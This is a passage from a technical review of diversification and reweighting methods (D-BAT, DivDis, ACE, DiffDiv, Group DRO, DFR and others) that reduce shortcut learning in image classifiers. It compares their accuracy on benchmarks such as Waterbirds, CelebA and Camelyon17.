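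| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, test distribution | ERM | D-BAT, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 12.3 | 90.2 | 27.1 | 90.1 |
| Digits and clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 88.8 |

The second ERM figure for Colored MNIST is higher because that version has five digits instead of ten. D-BAT does well on coloured digits and clothing even when the unlabeled images show objects that aren't in the task, probably because the same kind of shape features still work for the other digits and garments. On the photographs, D-BAT loses most of its gain when the unlabeled images contain no cars or trucks.

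The Waterbirds figures come from the original dataset, with 5% counterexamples. They are average accuracies on a test set with balanced backgrounds, so they don't show how much the worst group gained. On Office-Home, which contains everyday objects in several visual styles, a single D-BAT network did about as well as ERM.

### Hospitals and chest X-rays

Camelyon17, which has 455,954 labeled tissue images, is the largest test with a natural shift. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy at the test hospital, compared with 86.7% for NoisyStudent, the best competing method in the paper. NoisyStudent trains a first network on the labeled images, uses it to label the unlabeled ones, and trains a second network on both.

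The competing figures come from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), which also reports 91.4% for SwAV, a stronger method that the DivDis comparison leaves out. SwAV pretrains the network on unlabeled images before ordinary training. Given the variation between runs, SwAV and DivDis perform about equally well. ERM with altered copies of the training images, including changes of colour, reached 82.0%, so DivDis improves on a good version of ERM by about 8 points.

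The comparison is unfavourable to DivDis in one respect, because DivDis used unlabeled images from the validation hospital, while the competing methods used images from the test hospital. D-BAT reached 88.8% with unlabeled images from the validation hospital and 93.1% with those from the test hospital.

It is less certain that disagreement caused D-BAT's gain on this dataset. The best weight $\alpha$ for the disagreement term was 0.000001, the smallest Pagliardini and colleagues tried. At that weight, an unlabeled image influences training no more than a labeled one that the network already classifies correctly with 99.9999% confidence.

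Another possible explanation is batch normalisation, which rescales a network's features using averages over the images it processes. Simply passing the new hospital's images through the network could adapt these averages to the different staining. A run with the same unlabeled images and $\alpha=0$ would distinguish between the two explanations, but the values tried did not include zero.

DivDis brought a smaller gain on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and many patients with this condition already had a chest drain, which a network can use as a shortcut. The AUC rose from 0.717 under ERM to 0.737 for patients without a drain, and fell from 0.904 to 0.902 for patients with one. The unlabeled set contained equal numbers of images with and without drains. To build such a set, someone has to know about the shortcut and label the images for it, which removes much of the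 advantage of using unlabeled data.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement can also show that an input is unlike the training data. If one network gives a 100% probability that an image shows a 0 and another gives a 100% probability that it shows a 1, the ensemble's average is 50% for each, which correctly indicates high uncertainty. Ordinary ensembles often fail to detect such inputs because their members have learned the same feature and give the same wrong answer with high probability.

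Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with the other digits as unlabeled data. They tested the networks on artificial images $t\cdot\mathbf{1}+(1-t)\cdot\mathbf{0}$, with $t$ between −1 and 2. Values of $t$ near 0 and 1 give normal digits, and the rest give images unlike any in the training set. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the two digits. D-BAT ensembles, which are trained to disagree on the unlabeled data, were also uncertain far from that boundary, but how uncertain they were varied a lot between runs.

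In a larger test, four networks learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with images from the other five as unlabeled data. On CIFAR-100 images, ordinary ensembles often assigned probabilities above 90% to their predictions, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 70%. Accuracy on the five training classes fell only from 92% to 91.2%.

Later methods apply the idea in other settings. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains several heads to develop different biases and treats unlabeled examples on which they disagree as outliers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) needs no separate unlabeled set. It blurs a random 30% of the training images, trains the heads to classify the clean ones correctly, and encourages them to disagree on the blurred ones.

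Disagreement can also reveal whether a whole dataset has shifted in a harmful way. One test trains a critic to disagree with a deployed model on new data, and flags a harmful shift if the critic succeeds more often than it would on data from the source distribution. On a five-class heart-disease task with only 10 new patients, Marchant and colleagues raised the AUC for detecting a harmful shift from 0.821 to 0.908 by changing the critic's loss.

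In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues found that neither DivDis nor D-BAT produced much disagreement on ImageNet. They trained the last two layers of five copies of a pretrained network and counted how many different answers the five copies gave for each image. On slightly corrupted images, an ordinary ensemble gave an average of 1.09 different answers, while DivDis and D-BAT each gave 1.04.

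Rubinstein and colleagues' own method instead encourages the models to disagree on hard training images. In the version that best detected corrupted images, the five models gave an average of 5.00 different answers per image on both corrupted and ordinary ImageNet images, so at most one model could be right about almost any image. Because the count was the same for both, the researchers detected corrupted images with a score that also takes the models' confidence into account. This score averaged 3.98 on ordinary images and 4.16 on slightly corrupted ones.

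## Which unlabeled data and which starting network does disagreement need?

Training models to disagree works on some datasets and fails on others. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* shows that the outcome depends heavily on the unlabeled images and the pretrained network that training starts from. DivDis and D-BAT need different shares of unlabeled images on which the cues conflict, and switching from the best pretrained network to the second best can lower accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Later methods loosen the requirements on the unlabeled data, but their gains so far are modest or depend on a setting that is hard to choose.

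### The mix rate

The mix rate is the share of unlabeled images on which the core and spurious features imply different labels. It is 0.5 if half of the unlabeled birds appear on the wrong background, and 1 if all of them do. At 0, the two features are completely correlated in the unlabeled images, as they are in the source data, so these images can't help separate them.

A two-dimensional example shows why the mix rate matters. Each input has coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. The true rule is $x_1>0$ and the spurious rule is $x_2<0$. The source data contain only points on which the two rules agree. Every classifier's decision boundary is a straight line through the origin, and the first classifier has learned the spurious rule. The table shows the second classifier that each loss produces.

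| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, training one classifier at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1>0$, the true rule | $x_1>x_2$, an equal blend of both rules |
| 0.5 | $x_2>0$, the spurious rule reversed | $x_1>0$, the true rule |

At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT finds the true rule, as in the earlier example with two binary features. At 0.5, its loss is still lower when the two classifiers give opposite answers, but the only line that contradicts the first classifier everywhere is its reverse, which gets every source label wrong. The proof assumes that the classifiers output only probabilities of 0 or 1, so a single agreement makes the loss infinite. With probabilities in between, D-BAT still arrives at the reversed classifier if the disagreement term has enough weight.

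For DivDis, independence here means that the two classifiers agree on half of the unlabeled points. Suppose the mix rate $m$ is above 0.5. The true rule agrees with the spurious one on only $1-m$ of the points, so the second classifier has to copy the first on another $m-0.5$ of them. On all of these the first classifier is wrong. The second classifier's accuracy on the conflicting points is therefore

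$$1-\frac{m-0.5}{m}=\frac{1}{2m},$$

which is 100% at a mix rate of 0.5, 67% at 0.75 and 50% at 1.

The proof covers only the version of DivDis that trains one classifier at a time. The original version, which trains both classifiers at once, behaved similarly in experiments. It found both rules at a mix rate of 0.5 and missed the true rule at a mix rate of 1.

Image data showed the same pattern. On MNIST-CIFAR and on images that pair digits with clothing, D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. Moving away from the best mix rate lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, and both methods dropped to chance as the mix rate approached 0. Tuning the weight on the disagreement term for each mix rate did not change the pattern, and neither did training more classifiers.

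The effect was much smaller on photographs of faces. On a version of CelebA in which gender and hair colour are completely correlated, switching each method from its own best mix rate to the other's lowered average accuracy by 1.8 points for D-BAT (84.6% to 82.8%) and 1.3 points for DivDis (86.1% to 84.8%). A mix rate of 0 lowered it by 10 points for D-BAT and 13 for DivDis. The 30-point drops may therefore be specific to images made by joining two pictures, although losses in the worst group can be larger than the drop in average accuracy.

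A user can't calculate the mix rate without knowing both the true labels and the shortcut. Researchers know both for common benchmarks, and some of these benchmarks happen to have a mix rate that suits one method. For example, the Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so its mix rate is 0.5, the best value for DivDis.

### What diversity alone can't guarantee

Even with ideal unlabeled data, classifiers can disagree as much as the loss requires and still be useless. A flexible network can fit the source labels and still give $N$ target images any of the $2^N$ possible two-class labelings. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* proves that up to $2N-1$ classifiers can differ from one another on at least half of the target images while none of them labels more than half correctly.

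The table shows how this works with four target images. R means that a classifier labels the image correctly, and W means that it doesn't.

| Classifier | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | R | R | W | W | 50% |
| B | R | W | R | W | 50% |
| C | R | W | W | R | 50% |
| D | W | W | R | R | 50% |
| E | W | R | W | R | 50% |
| F | W | R | R | W | 50% |
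| G | W | W | W | W | 0% |

With two classes, two classifiers give the same answer on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Any two rows of the table match in at most two places, so every pair of classifiers disagrees on at least half of the images. Yet none of the seven does better than chance. The general proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of $2N$ binary strings of length $N$ in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. Flipping the same positions in every string can turn one of them into the true labels without changing where any two strings differ. The other $2N-1$ strings then match the true labels in at most half of their positions. Such codes exist whenever $N$ is a power of two, so with 1,024 target images there could be 2,047 diverse classifiers that do no better than chance.

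The proof shows that such a set exists, but not that training would find it. Real networks don't label images arbitrarily, so something other than the diversity loss must steer them towards useful rules. The remaining candidate is the network's biases, which come from its architecture and pretraining.

To test this, the paper measured how natural a rule is for a given type of network. It trained two networks from different random weights on labels produced by the rule and counted how often they agreed on new images. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the classifiers found by D-BAT and DivDis scored 0.82 and 0.81, close to the true labels (0.83) and well above random labels (0.63). But their accuracy was only 60.1% and 57.3%, so the methods had found rules that were natural for the network but different from the intended one.

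Pretraining can make disagreement methods more accurate. On Waterbirds, starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones raised worst-group accuracy from 28.9% to 81.3% for DivDis and from 25.3% to 59.1% for D-BAT. The agreement scores were high either way. Pretraining apparently changed which rules the network learns most readily.

### The choice of pretrained network

The paper compared ten starting networks, six of which appear below. The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracies on the version without counterexamples, and the Office-Home figures are average accuracies on a new visual style. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer architecture than ResNet-50. "Labels" means the network was pretrained to predict ImageNet's labels. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are methods for pretraining on the same images without labels.

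| Starting network | Waterbirds: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random weights | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ViT, labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
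| ViT, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |

No network was best on both datasets. The ResNet-50 pretrained with labels, which the developers of both methods also used, was best on Waterbirds. With the second-best network, D-BAT scored 10.5 points lower and DivDis 21.1 points lower. ImageNet accuracy did not predict the best network either, since the MAE network was the most accurate of the pretrained networks on ImageNet but was not the best on either of these datasets.

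Disagreement made a large difference on Waterbirds but very little on Office-Home. With the MAE network, D-BAT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 11.9% to 55.5%. On Office-Home, ERM with a good network beat D-BAT with every other network in the comparison, though not D-BAT with the same network, and DivDis did worse than ERM from most starting networks. A user who doesn't know of a specific shortcut would probably gain more on Office-Home from trying several pretrained networks than from adding a disagreement loss.

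Some of the failures may be due to poor training rather than the networks' biases. All runs used plain SGD with the same learning rate, which may not suit every architecture. With the DINO network on Office-Home, DivDis reached only 10.3% while ERM reached 55.5%, and a gap that large is hard to explain by the choice of feature alone.

Training more classifiers did not make up for a worse network. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's best classifier stayed at 57.1% as the number of classifiers rose from two to five, because the later ones reached only about 45%. DivDis stayed between 48% and 52% and got worse with 64 heads, possibly because its loss averages over all pairs of heads, so each pair contributes little when there are many. Extra heads helped DivDis on the four-block collages, which had more than two features to find. Waterbirds has one known shortcut, so a third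 classifier may have nothing useful left to learn.

### The best network depends on the unlabeled data

The two choices also interact. Another experiment compared a ResNet-18 with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network without the ResNet's built-in image processing. Changing only the unlabeled images reversed which network succeeded.

The true task was to separate five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. The researchers took two other ways of dividing the images, one that comes naturally to an MLP and one that comes naturally to a ResNet-18. They kept about 12,000 training images on which both of these shortcuts gave the correct label. An MLP trained on them should learn the first shortcut and a ResNet-18 the second. They then built two sets of about 24,000 unlabeled images and trained D-BAT on each:

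| Mix rate for the MLP's shortcut | Mix rate for the ResNet-18's shortcut | MLP accuracy | ResNet-18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT worked when the network's shortcut conflicted with the true label on every unlabeled image, and did little better than guessing when the shortcut conflicted with the label on half of them. The mix rate therefore depends on the network as well as the data. The same unlabeled images can have a mix rate of 1 for one network and 0.5 for another that relies on a different shortcut.

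The researchers designed this dataset to produce the reversal, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how common it is. The contrast was also weaker for another pair of networks. A vision transformer scored 76.4% on the unlabeled data that suited it and 68.1% on the data that suited the ResNet-18. The experiment covers only D-BAT because DivDis's loss and joint training make a similar test hard to design.

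*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* suggests estimating the mix rate and combining the two losses accordingly, or collecting unlabeled data with a suitable mix rate. It also suggests giving each classifier a different architecture and pretraining.

### Asking for disagreement on only some images

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only a lower bound on the mix rate, not its exact value. The method encourages two heads to disagree only on the unlabeled images where they are already closest to disagreeing.

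The table below uses invented probabilities to show two heads classifying four unlabeled images. The last two columns give the probability that only one head predicts "waterbird".

| Image | Head A: waterbird | Head B: waterbird | Only A | Only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.420 |
| Landbird on water | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.385 | 0.135 |
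| Landbird on land | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.095 |

With a lower bound of 0.5, ACE selects half of the images, one for each direction of disagreement. The landbird on water has the highest probability in the "only A" column, so ACE trains head A to classify it as a waterbird and head B to classify it as a landbird. It swaps these labels for the waterbird on land. Head A started with a slight preference for the background and head B with a slight preference for the bird, and training strengthens both preferences. ACE does not train the heads to disagree about the other two images, where the correct rules agree.

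Let $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ be the probabilities that the two heads give to "waterbird". Let $T_A$ be the $k$ images that are most likely to be waterbirds according to head A alone, and $T_B$ the $k$ images for head B alone. The loss on the unlabeled images is

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in T_A}\log\left[p_A(x)\,(1-p_B(x))\right]-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in T_B}\log\left[(1-p_A(x))\,p_B(x)\right].$$

For a batch of 64 images, a lower bound of 0.5 gives $k=16$ and a lower bound of 0.1 gives $k=3$. ACE selects new images in every batch and usually raises the bound gradually from zero during training.

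If each kind of conflict is at least as common as the bound assumes, two heads that follow the two correct rules have a loss of zero. Daniels and colleagues prove that this pair also has the lowest possible loss under D-BAT only at a mix rate of 1, and under DivDis only when the two rules are statistically independent. The best mix rate for DivDis therefore depends on how common the classes are. It is 0.5 if either rule splits the images evenly, but 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if each rule assigns 10% of the images to the rarer class.

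A minimum loss of zero doesn't mean training will reach the right pair, since other pairs can have zero loss too. ERM also passes this test, because it doesn't penalise any answer on unlabeled data.

### How well does selective disagreement work?

The main test of ACE used six datasets, including MNIST-CIFAR, Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, in which the core and spurious features are completely correlated. It measured how accurately the two heads recovered both features at mix rates from 0.1 to 1. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, which confirms the earlier finding on more datasets, including text.

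ACE also depended on the mix rate, but more predictably. With a lower bound of 0.5, it beat the other methods at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that, where the loss forces disagreement on images that should get the same label. With a lower bound of 0.1, it was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1 but lost accuracy as the mix rate rose. A low bound is therefore safer, but setting it far below the true mix rate reduces accuracy because the loss then uses only a few of the informative images.

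Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on the original Waterbirds, which has some counterexamples. The ranges are standard deviations between runs.

| Method | Average accuracy, bird | Average accuracy, background | Worst group, bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
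| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

ACE beat DivDis by 3.2 points on the worst group, which is well within the variation between runs. Its 17.8-point lead in recognising the background is much clearer, so ACE seems to separate the two cues better. But the choice of bound mattered more than the choice between ACE and DivDis. With a bound of 0.1, ACE did little better than ERM on the worst group, and the bound of 0.5 equals the true mix rate.

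DivDis scores much lower here than in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, which reports 85.6% for the worst group. The original experiments used a rebuilt copy of Waterbirds, randomly altered the training images, and chose settings on labelled validation data. Daniels and colleagues trained for only five passes through the data and chose settings without target labels. The copy of the dataset and the image alterations may matter a lot. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* used the standard copy without altered images, and DivDis reached 70.5% on the completely correlated version, compared with 82.4% in its own paper. The table is a fair comparison under one set of conditions, but it doesn't show that ACE beats DivDis at its best.

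D-BAT's low accuracy seems to come mostly from its first network. When the researchers gave one classifier the bird labels and the other the background labels, D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. If the first network mixes both cues, the second has a poor rule to disagree with.

ACE's settings can be chosen without target labels, because its total loss on held-out source and unlabeled target images tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. For DivDis and D-BAT, how well the same measure tracked accuracy depended on the mix rate.

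The loss can also help choose the lower bound. In theory, it stays about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rises. This pattern was strong on the synthetic images and moderate on Waterbirds and CelebA. But finding where the loss starts to rise takes many training runs, and Daniels and colleagues knew the true mix rates when they picked their threshold. They also acknowledge that the heads can still disagree based on an irrelevant feature, as long as both fit the source labels. Aligned AI, which employs some of the researchers, partly funded the work, and a patent is pending.

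### Generating the unlabeled images

If no suitable target images are available, a generative model might supply them. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise step by step. They trained it on data in which all the cues were completely correlated, but it still produced some combinations that were absent from the training images, such as new pairings of colour and shape.

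The number of new combinations depends on when training stops. Early in training, the model generates many, but the images are poor. Later, it reproduces the training images well, including their correlations, so the useful images come from the stage in between. Stopping time therefore partly controls the mix rate, but measuring the share of new combinations required a classifier trained on uncorrelated data, which a user wouldn't have.

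The method, called DiffDiv, trained ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on 3,000 generated images, using five disagreement losses. For each case, the table shows the share of networks that no longer relied mainly on the easiest cue, under the loss that made this share largest.

| Dataset | Easiest cue | No disagreement | Generated images | Real images without the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
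| Coloured shapes | colour | 0% | 11% | 16% |
| UTKFace | ethnicity | 0% | 23% | 38% |
| CelebA | pale skin | 0% | 9% | 14% |

The abstract overstates the result by describing the method as sufficient to remove dependence on shortcuts, since at least 77% of the networks still relied on them. A few good networks out of 100 could be enough if someone can identify them. But accuracy on the original task also fell, from 85.7% to 65.0% in the CelebA run with 9%. The study assigned each network to the cue on which it scored highest, so a network that had learned little could count as having left the shortcut. Ensemble accuracy on the neglected cues is better evidence, and it rose for every dataset and loss, though only by 0.5 to 8.2 points.

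### Using hard training images or the test images themselves

The ImageNet method from Rubinstein and colleagues needs no unlabeled data, because its models disagree on hard training images. The disagreement term for each image has the weight

$$\alpha_n=\frac{\text{loss on image } n}{(\text{average loss in the batch})^2}.$$

An image with twice the average loss has a weight of 1 when the average is 2 and a weight of 4 when the average has fallen to 0.5. Disagreement therefore matters more once the models have learned the task. The method compares only one random pair of models per batch, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of pairs.

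Averaging the predictions of five such models gave 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects as drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Averaging fifty gave 53.8%, while a single ordinary model reached 44.7%. But when the researchers used test labels to pick the best of five individual models, an ordinary ensemble with varied training settings did better than the dedicated diversification methods. The gain seems to come from combining models that make different mistakes rather than from finding one model with a better rule. Hard images are also an uncertain substitute for images on which cues conflict, as the experiments with Just Train Twice showed.

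*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, July 2026) applies diversification after training, while the network is already in use. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network to new, unlabeled images, usually by changing its normalisation layers so that its predictions become more confident. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues show that this goal doesn't determine how accurate the adapted network will be. They adapted the same network to blurred images five times, changing only the random seed. The final uncertainty was nearly identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest uncertainty had the second-lowest accuracy, so confidence couldn't have identified the most accurate run.

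The method adapts several copies of the normalisation layers at once, encourages them to differ in their predictions, parameters or input gradients, and averages their predictions. On corrupted ImageNet images that arrived one at a time, a vision transformer's average accuracy was 60.6% with the best earlier method, 62.2% with several copies and no diversity penalty, and 63.4% with several copies and a penalty on similar predictions. More than half of the gain therefore came from using several copies.

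Much of the gain also came from preventing occasional failures. With a ResNet-50, penalizing similar input gradients raised average accuracy across 15 types of corruption by 2.5 points. Of these, 1.6 points came from fog, where the earlier method had been unstable and accuracy rose from 35.1% to 58.9%.

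## How much robustness does each method buy under the same test?

Most of the gains described so far come from papers that introduced a method and chose which methods to compare it with. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers rarely compare such methods with similar ones, and that the methods make different assumptions about the available data. A few studies have run several methods under one protocol. In these studies, Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) usually raise worst-group accuracy by 10 points or more if they have group labels and enough minority examples. Methods that rely on a network's own errors raise it less. Suppressing one shortcut can also lower accuracy on images where another shortcut misleads the network.

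### Twenty methods without group labels

In the largest comparison, Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to test 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each method and dataset they tried 16 random combinations of training settings, picked the best on validation data and repeated it with three random seeds.

The main results use no group labels, even for validation. Methods that need groups treat each class as a group, so Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst class and DFR refits the last layer with balanced classes. These are some of the worst-group accuracies, in percent, including results on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays.

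| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CheXpert | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 41.7 | 59.9 |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0 | 53.0 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 52.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Class resampling | 70.0 | 74.1 | 66.8 | 74.3 | 64.3 |
| Group DRO on classes | 73.1 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 74.7 | 64.5 |
| DFR on classes | 89.0 | 73.7 | 63.8 | 75.8 | 66.2 |

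DFR's average lead of 6.3 points over ERM comes entirely from the three datasets in the table where it gained and a fourth, another set of X-rays. On the other eight, it did slightly worse than ERM on average. Much of the gain on CelebA and CheXpert comes from ordinary class balancing, since class resampling did about as well there. On Waterbirds, DFR probably benefits because it normally refits the last layer on validation images with balanced backgrounds. A similar method that refits on the training images reached only 76.3%.

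Yang and colleagues also balanced the data separately for the feature extractor and the last layer, and averaged the results by type of shift. Balancing for the last layer raised accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 under class imbalance. It added nothing when some attribute values were rare, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points when the test data contained attribute values absent from training, such as new backgrounds. Balancing for the feature extractor never changed accuracy by more than 1.1 points. Most of the progress is therefore on shifts that a better last layer can correct.

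Real group labels help Group DRO a lot. It reached 89.0% on CelebA and 78.6% on Waterbirds in this benchmark's results, which Park and colleagues reprint. Group labels on the training set made little difference to ERM and Just Train Twice (JTT), which don't use them in training.

A user without group labels can still avoid the worst model choices by stopping training when validation accuracy on the worst class is highest. On six datasets, this rule gave worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point, compared with 15.0 points below for stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy. However, the rule works only if the shortcut hurts one class more than the other. If 5% of the validation images in each class have a misleading background, a network that uses only the background scores 95% on both classes, so worst-class accuracy doesn't reveal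 that the network fails on those images.

Across the trained models, higher worst-group accuracy was correlated with lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, so a chest X-ray model that misses fewer sick patients in its worst group may raise more false alarms.

### The same methods with group labels

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compared ERM with three of the main methods on six datasets. Every run used the same optimiser and the same pretrained ResNet-50, and the network was tested as it stood at the end of training. Waterbirds-2S adds a photo agency's watermark as a second shortcut. In Spawrious, the network must classify images whose locations are misleading, with either one location per class or several classes sharing several locations. The figures are worst-group accuracies, in percent.

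| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 86.3 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
| Waterbirds-2S | 66.5 | 85.6 | 83.1 | 89.6 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 80.5 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| CelebA | 44.8 | 87.6 | 49.8 | 89.9 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1 | 80.1 | 53.7 | 71.9 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1 | 40.2 | 26.6 | 44.1 |

DFR did best on five of the six datasets, although it takes the least compute. JTT did worse than ERM on both versions of Spawrious. The protocol may put JTT at a disadvantage, because JTT's results depend heavily on its settings and on when training stops. The JTT paper reports 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 49.8% here.

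All three methods did much worse on a harder task with almost no examples in the worst groups. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from random weights to tell cats from dogs in 8,000 images with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of images. All four would disagree with the label in only about one image in 160,000, so the training set probably contained no such images. Worst-group accuracy was 0.0% for ERM, 0.2% for JTT, 34.4% for Group DRO and 43.6% for DFR. Randomising all four shortcuts during training raised it to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animal alone.

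Alavi's own method, PEEL, edits the shortcuts in the training images. It reached 94.0% on Waterbirds with exact background swaps, but only 80.0% when a generative model made the edits, because many of those edits failed to change the background.

### Eight minority examples per group

In April 2026, the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested conditions more like those of a small medical project. Its five datasets show squares on bright or dark backgrounds, smiling faces with a watermark, blond and non-blond people, tissue from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles. The first four each have two versions, one in which the shortcut is misleading for 2% of each class and one in which it is misleading for 2% of a single class. Each of these eight versions has 800 training and 200 validation images, so every minority group has eight training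 images and two validation images.

Each method was used to repair the same ResNet-18, trained by ERM from random weights. Three of the methods, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), come from research on explaining networks' decisions. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC estimate the direction in feature space that encodes the shortcut. P-ClArC removes this direction from the features, while RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to it. CFKD uses a generative model to alter an image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then checks whether the true class has also changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

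These are averages over all nine versions, in percent, with true group labels for the methods that need them:

| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

CFKD's lead is hard to interpret because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. The other methods had no such source of information. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped develop CFKD.

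The researchers refitted DFR's last layer on only 32 training images, eight from each group, to give every method the same data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. On the follicles, where each group supplied 93 images, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the highest of any method on that dataset. Its low average is therefore due more to the shortage of refitting data than to the method itself.

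DFR usually converged within a few passes through its data. Group DRO often needed several hundred passes, sometimes more than a thousand, although no run took more than two hours on these small datasets. CFKD took the most computation because it generated four altered images for every original. When the researchers had to infer the group labels by clustering heat maps of the network's decisions, they got usable labels for only five of the nine versions.

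### Does tuned ERM still match specialised methods?

The best-known warning about weak comparisons is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Their test suite, DomainBed, measures how well networks handle a new kind of data, or domain. It had seven datasets, nine methods and three ways to choose settings. Carefully tuned ERM performed as well as the best methods across all the datasets. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since nobody can tune it on a domain they haven't seen.

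The result still held two years later for the methods compared in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022). On five DomainBed datasets, average accuracy was 63.3% for ERM, 60.9% for Group DRO and 63.6% for the best of the three other established methods listed. Weight averaging and the feature-reconstruction penalty have since each reached almost 67% on the same datasets, though a gain of three or four points is small compared with the gains on CelebA.

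Group DRO does badly on DomainBed partly because its groups there are the training domains, not combinations of label and shortcut. In the two-class Colored MNIST used to test spectral decoupling, colour matches the label in 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other. Colour is therefore a better cue than the digit's shape in both domains, and giving more weight to either one can't change that. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists test accuracies of 21.1% for ERM and 21.2% for Group DRO. Its own method reached 59.9%, but most of the others stayed below 24%.

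The warning has held up best for methods that must infer which cue is spurious. JTT, for example, averaged 60.1% in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, against 59.9% for ERM. The warning applies much less to methods that use labels for the shortcut, which beat ERM by wide margins on CelebA and UrbanCars.

### When there are two shortcuts

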